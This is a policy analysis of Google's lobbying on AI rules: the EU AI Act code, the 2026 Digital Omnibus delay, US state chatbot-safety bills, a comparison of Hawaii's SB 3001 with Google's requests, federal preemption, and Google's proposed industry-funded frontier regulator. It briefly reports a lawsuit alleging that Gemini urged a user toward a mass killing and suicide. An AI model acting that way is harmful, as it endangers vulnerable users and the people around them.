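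The change on discrimination is the best European evidence that Google helped narrow a rule, because the drafters changed the original wording in the way Google had requested. The two companies' shared wording suggests that they coordinated, as the report argues, but it also means that nobody can credit the change to Google alone. There is also a legal argument for the change, since the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and lenders were using biased software long before those existed. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the drafters could have kept discrimination on the list. Moving it left more of the testing to businesses such as the bank.

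The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, and Google announced on 30 July that it would sign. In Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Walker wrote that the final text came closer to Europe's economic goals "than where it began". He remained concerned about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Google still accepted every measure, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Kroet (2025) reported that Meta was then the only large American technology company to have refused.

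Google's signature on the Code counts against the claim that it rejects all regulation of models. Meta refused to sign, which shows that a large developer could stay out, and regulators can now judge Google against its public commitments. But Google would have had to obey the Act anyway, and it signed only after the drafters had softened parts of the Code. Walker's comparison with the early drafts suggests that these changes helped persuade Google to sign.

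CCIA Europe, a trade association that represents Google, still called the final text disproportionate and said the copyright section "has worsened", according to Agence Europe. Google signed the text despite the association's objections.

### Delay and simplification in 2026

The EU has since postponed part of the Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council gave it final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028. The law did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to a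 timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

In the loan example, Google already has duties for Gemini, while the bank's duties for high-risk systems don't begin for more than a year. Until then, the Act does not require anyone to test the loan tool itself for discrimination, although other laws on lending and equal treatment still apply.

In its *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), the German association Bitkom asked lawmakers to fast-track the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Another German association, eco (2026), wanted extra time for general-purpose models as well, which the amending law did not grant. Google belongs to both, according to its June 2026 entry in the German Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). In that entry, Google favours simplifying existing digital laws over adding new ones,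 but does not ask for a delay to the AI Act. When Google wrote to German policymakers about the wider Digital Omnibus package in 2026, it objected to a privacy proposal that would let people set their consent to tracking in their browsers.

People can want a lighter Act without having a commercial interest in it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the law overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes only gave Brussels more time. By contrast, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claimed in January 2026 that the package was largely the result of lobbying by technology companies, and that Google and Meta had courted far-right politicians. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google to respond to these claims and lists it as not having done so, though the lack of a response does not confirm them.

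Google has been much more forthcoming about a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. In a 2026 paper in the German lobby register, Google listed fifteen problems with the second draft and asked the drafters to delete many measures or make them optional. Some of its objections are technical and reasonable, such as its warning that public detection tools could help people defeat watermarks. Google signed the final code on 24 July 2026, again with reservations. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warned that more regulatory complexity could contradict Europe's goal of simplification.

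One of the measures Google wanted to delete encouraged developers to include a tool that lets deployers add visible labels. Google argued that deployers "are better placed to determine how and when to label", much as it had argued about high-risk uses in 2022. But the measure would have left that decision with deployers and only encouraged Google to supply the tool.

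## Drafting the rules: chatbot bills, preemption and an industry-funded regulator

In 2026 several state legislatures considered bills on chatbots and children, and Google supported some of them. Critics argued that the company was helping to write laws that would barely affect it.

### Six similar bills

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published in March 2026, compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a law Oregon had just passed. The bills would require chatbots to tell users regularly that they are not talking to a human, and operators to prevent responses that prompt suicidal thoughts. They would also give minors extra protection, such as a ban on sexual content.

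The bills differed from Oregon's law in ways that worried safety advocates. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. They also restricted lawsuits. The most restrictive let only the state attorney general enforce the law, so an injured family could not sue under it. The bills also limited when the rules for children applied. Hawaii's required a company to have "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's required the minor to hold an account.

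The right to sue affects Google directly. In March 2026 a father sued the company over his son's death, alleging that Gemini had urged the son to prepare a mass killing and, later, to end his own life, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). Families can already bring such cases, but a chatbot law with a right to sue would let them base their claims on specific duties.

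Google voiced support for the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Transformer wrote that their shared wording suggested some coordination. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said lobbyists were supplying full bill texts. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the carve-outs or its part in the drafting. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, the trade association Google helps fund, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions.

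The accusation that industry lobbyists wrote the legislation is weakest in Colorado. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* reported that parents and advocates believed Google lobbyists had written the state's bill, but it cited no document. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 29 May. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after using a chatbot, had asked him to veto it because its "technically feasible" standard deferred too much to companies (Murray, 2026, *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*). Supporters disagreed, and Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026) called it the strongest law of its kind in the country.

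In Nebraska, a Google representative testified for the bill in February, and the committee recorded no opponents, according to the Nebraska Legislature (2026). Legislators added it to a farm-data bill, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which the governor approved on 14 April. Arizona's bill passed both chambers and went to the governor in June, according to Ungovr's *Arizona*.

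### What Google asked for in Hawaii

Hawaii publishes the testimony it receives, so readers can compare Google's requests there with the law. Google supported the bill, SB 3001, at a Senate hearing on 10 February and submitted a list of proposed amendments, which is in the same file as *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (Tolentino, 2026). Google proposed further changes in March and April, and Governor Josh Green signed the bill on 14 July.

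| Google's request | What happened |
|---|---|
| February: leave out chatbots built into other products | Exempt by mid-March, covered again by the end of March; the final law covers only "AI companions" |
| February: leave out people who use a chatbot without an account | The final law covers only people with an account or profile |
| February: delete a clause that Google read as a private right of action | The final law creates no private right of action |
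| February: remind users every three hours, not every hour | The final law requires hourly reminders for minors, or a permanent disclaimer |
| February: allow a year to prepare | The law took effect when the governor signed it |
| March: don't count ads based on activity on a company's own sites as "targeted advertising" | The final law has no advertising rule |
| April: delete a list of manipulative techniques and romantic claims that chatbots must avoid with minors | Legislators deleted the list, but banned outputs that discourage minors from leaving |
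| April: replace a section with a duty to offer screen-time and account tools | Adopted in nearly the same words |

Google thus got much of what it wanted, most clearly on systems integrated into other applications. The original bill expressly covered these systems, but the next versions exempted them after Google asked for their removal. No other large technology company submitted written testimony for the February hearing. A House committee deleted the exemptions in March, and on 1 April Google asked for them to be restored.

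Other groups wanted the same things by then. The trade associations CTIA and CCIA asked legislators to restore the exemptions, in letters filed alongside the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). The attorney general's office had warned in February that limits on emotional or romantic statements might violate the First Amendment, and recommended deleting them. Google's testimony is good evidence that it sought to narrow the bill, but not that it alone succeeded in doing so.

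Some of Google's reasons for the changes are better than others. It pointed out that Google Maps uses AI to suggest places and that Gemini can summarise a document in Google Docs. Maps users would gain no protection from being reminded every few hours that it is not a person. But the exemption covered any "feature within another software application" that was not itself a conversational service, however personal the conversation became. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, in testimony filed with Hayashi (2026), said this would exempt Gemini altogether. That overstates the exemption, because the stand-alone Gemini app is a conversational service. But a separate exemption for virtual assistants on consumer devices might have covered Gemini on a phone.

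The final law may still exclude the Gemini app. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a system counts as an AI companion only if its design simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Google told legislators that it builds Gemini to help prevent the simulation of human-like relationships, so it could argue that the law does not apply. Google's April testimony did not propose this definition. Legislators added it in the last round of negotiations, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. -26* (2026).

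Google was less convincing when it argued that operators could meet the bill's requirements only for users who had logged in. That is true of parental controls, but a chatbot can tell any user that it is a machine, and Google testified that it refers users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services "regardless of age".

Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, warned that a company could avoid the rules by never asking users their age. He wanted the rules to apply whenever a company "should reasonably know" a user's age. The Chamber of Progress thought the bill's existing wording could already force companies to verify ages or gather too much data on people's behavior, according to Transformer. Hawaii kept the narrower test instead of Tobin's wording, which would not have required identity documents but would have pushed companies to infer ages from what users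 write.

In its April testimony, Google also contradicted itself. It praised the bill for requiring measures against "the simulation of romantic or sentient personas for minors", then asked legislators, without giving a reason, to delete the paragraph that listed romantic claims and techniques for fostering emotional dependency. The attorney general's office had noted that the bill left "emotional dependency" undefined, but it proposed definitions and wanted to delete only one item, which it considered redundant.

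The law leaves enforcement to the state. Hawaii's consumer protection office asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, a lawyer and an investigator, but the act contains no appropriation. The Colorado General Assembly's final fiscal note, *HB 26-1263* (2026), likewise provides no money and projects "minimal state workload". Jaisimha, who had worked at Microsoft and Amazon, noted that the chatbot laws in California, Washington and Oregon all let affected people sue. He said potential liability was a major consideration when companies decided whether to pay for safety changes.

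The European argument about who should bear responsibility also arose over Hawaii's law. Under that law, a developer is not liable when a third party builds a companion on its model and breaks the law. Aidgentic, a small company that builds on such models, had opposed the original bill, arguing that the important safeguards are inside the model, where a small business cannot change them. The clause protecting developers was already in the bill when Google asked legislators in March to reword it.

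Trade associations that Google helps fund took a harder line than Google did. CCIA and NetChoice both opposed the bill, and *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition* (Bos, 2026) gives NetChoice's objections. Critics who attribute every association's position to Google would therefore misstate Google's position in Hawaii.

### One national rule

When Google asked Hawaii to require reminders every three hours, it said it wanted to match California and New York and avoid "an unworkable patchwork of laws across the 50 states". Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, would remove that problem. Congress can preempt narrowly by setting a national standard that overrides only conflicting state rules. It can also bar states from regulating a subject without replacing their laws.

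In its 2025 response on the federal AI Action Plan, Google asked for preemption and a national framework for frontier models. Some members of Congress wanted to go further, and that May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. President Trump later issued an executive order asserting federal control over AI regulation. In testimony filed with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026), a Hawaii resident urged senators not to be deterred by an order whose legality was uncertain.

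By June 2026 Google was wording the request more gently. It said in its white paper that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on matters of national security, but did not say which state laws federal law should override, or when.

There is a strong case for a national rule on frontier models. A developer usually releases the same model in every state, and a state regulator has no access to the classified intelligence needed to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Fifty sets of tests and reports would also burden a small developer more than Google.

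This reasoning is much less persuasive for chatbots. Hawaii's legislators don't need classified information to decide how often a chatbot should remind a child that it is a machine. An operator that gives hourly reminders everywhere also complies with any state law that requires one every three hours. Uniformity would save some engineering work, but it would also stop states from setting stricter rules than Congress.

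Opponents mainly object to Congress overriding state laws before it has passed strong rules of its own. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, doubted that Congress would pass strong AI safety legislation. He said in Axios' *AI+ Government* that to do something "mediocre or weak, and then preempt the states is a nonstarter". If Congress overrides state laws first, companies have no binding rules until it agrees on new ones, and they have less reason to help it agree. Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state law stand until an equivalent federal duty takes effect, an option Google's white paper does not discuss.

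### The frontier AI regulatory organization

Google's white paper proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, a private body that industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as the overseer. The board would combine independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not specify the proportions. Because the FARO could pay market salaries, Google expects it to attract experts whom a government agency could not afford.

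A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google considers computing power a poor measure of risk, but would accept a first threshold of 10^26 training operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, the California bill it opposed in 2024. NIST or the FARO would then replace that threshold with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

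Each member would publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the member would set risk thresholds and the safeguards for each, and explain how it protects unreleased models from theft and responds to critical incidents. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the member would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. The member would also give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive national security fields.

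Independent auditors would check once a year whether the company had followed its framework. These would be "procedural" audits, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could respond to their findings and plan corrections before the report was finalised. The report would then go to the FARO in confidence. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, developers "could be required" to submit their models to substantive audits.

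It is unclear how much of this would be binding. Google's models for the FARO include FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, and the body that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid. Google describes such organisations as private bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members" under a government agency's ultimate veto, but Walker wrote of "independent, voluntary audits" when announcing the paper. Both descriptions could be accurate if audits start out voluntary and become compulsory later, but Google sets no date for the change and names no penalty for a company that refuses. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry. The American Medical Association, another of Google's examples, is a professional society that doctors can choose not to join, and state boards issue their licences. A FARO modelled on the association rather than on FINRA would have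 little power over a company that ignored it.

The differences from SB 1047 are easiest to see provision by provision.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | Google's FARO |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required, with a redacted version published | Developer publishes a framework and follows it |
| Outside audits | Required every year from 2026 | Yearly check against the developer's own framework; voluntary in Walker's announcement |
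| Who sees the results | The attorney general, and the public in redacted form | The FARO, in confidence |
| Liability | The state could sue for penalties, mainly after harm occurred | Not addressed |
| Whistleblowers | Protected from retaliation | Not addressed |
| Stopping a release | Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer attests that it followed its framework; no stated power to block a release |

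Google is more open to regulation than it was in 2024. It now accepts a specialised regulator for frontier models, published safety frameworks, incident reporting, checks before release and, eventually, audits of the models themselves. It objected to evaluations before release when California proposed them, though partly because a state would be in charge. Google leaves out the provisions that would hurt a developer most when something goes wrong: penalties, protection for employees who report problems, and an authority that can block a launch. It also leaves the public with only the company's own account of its safety work.

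A full audit report might show an attacker where a company's defences are weak. That risk justifies removing the sensitive passages, as SB 1047 would have allowed, but not withholding the auditors' conclusions.

### Which harms get a regulator

Google would apply this regime only to frontier models. For chatbots and other widely used AI products, it wants the government to rely on existing laws and amend them where necessary. Gregory Gondwe, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, argues in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026) that this division is the most important part of the plan. He says Google treats cyberattacks and biological weapons as exceptional, and everything else as familiar enough for existing law.

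Gondwe objects that existing laws depend on identifying a specific act, an injured person and a responsible institution, while much of the harm from AI builds up through many small decisions. Managers may use automated tools to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals without any single decision clearly breaking the law. A local newspaper may lose readers to chatbots that summarise its reporting without copying any one article. A FARO would have no authority over either case.

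Gondwe is right about the boundary, but Congress could still strengthen employment or competition law if frontier models had a separate regulator. Different agencies already handle aircraft safety and workplace discrimination. The harm he describes would follow if legislators concluded from Google's classification that everyday AI needed little attention, or if preemption removed state laws on everyday AI while Congress concentrated on weapons.

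Gondwe also worries about industry control, because AI companies would pay for the FARO, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. Google wants that board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", which could make it harder to justify delaying a release. Google hopes other countries would automatically accept models the FARO had verified, so its weaknesses would spread abroad. Rather than reject the idea outright, Gondwe proposes a public-interest majority on the board, funding required by law and administered independently, public summaries of audits, and limits on officials moving between the regulator and the companies.

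Google's main answer to concerns about independence is federal supervision. Walker made the same comparison with FINRA in an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Supervision would help if the agency could overrule the FARO and had enough experts of its own to know when to do so. But Google proposes a private body because the government struggles to hire such experts, so the agency would probably depend on the FARO's judgement. Gondwe's changes to the board and funding would address those concerns more directly and still let the FARO pay high salaries.

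Google has a better reply on everyday harms. The white paper proposes federal rules requiring chatbots to carry persistent disclaimers, filter out sexual or romantic content for children and direct people who mention self-harm to crisis services. The rules would also ban game-like rewards that encourage unhealthy use, and require watermarks or similar markers on AI-generated media. These would be legal duties on widely used products, so Gondwe's criticism does not apply to all of them.

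The paper does not say who would enforce the children's rules or whether families could sue. It also asks Congress to stop chatbots from promoting "emotional dependency" in children. Less than three months earlier, Google had asked Hawaii to delete a paragraph that would have required companies to take reasonable measures against this.
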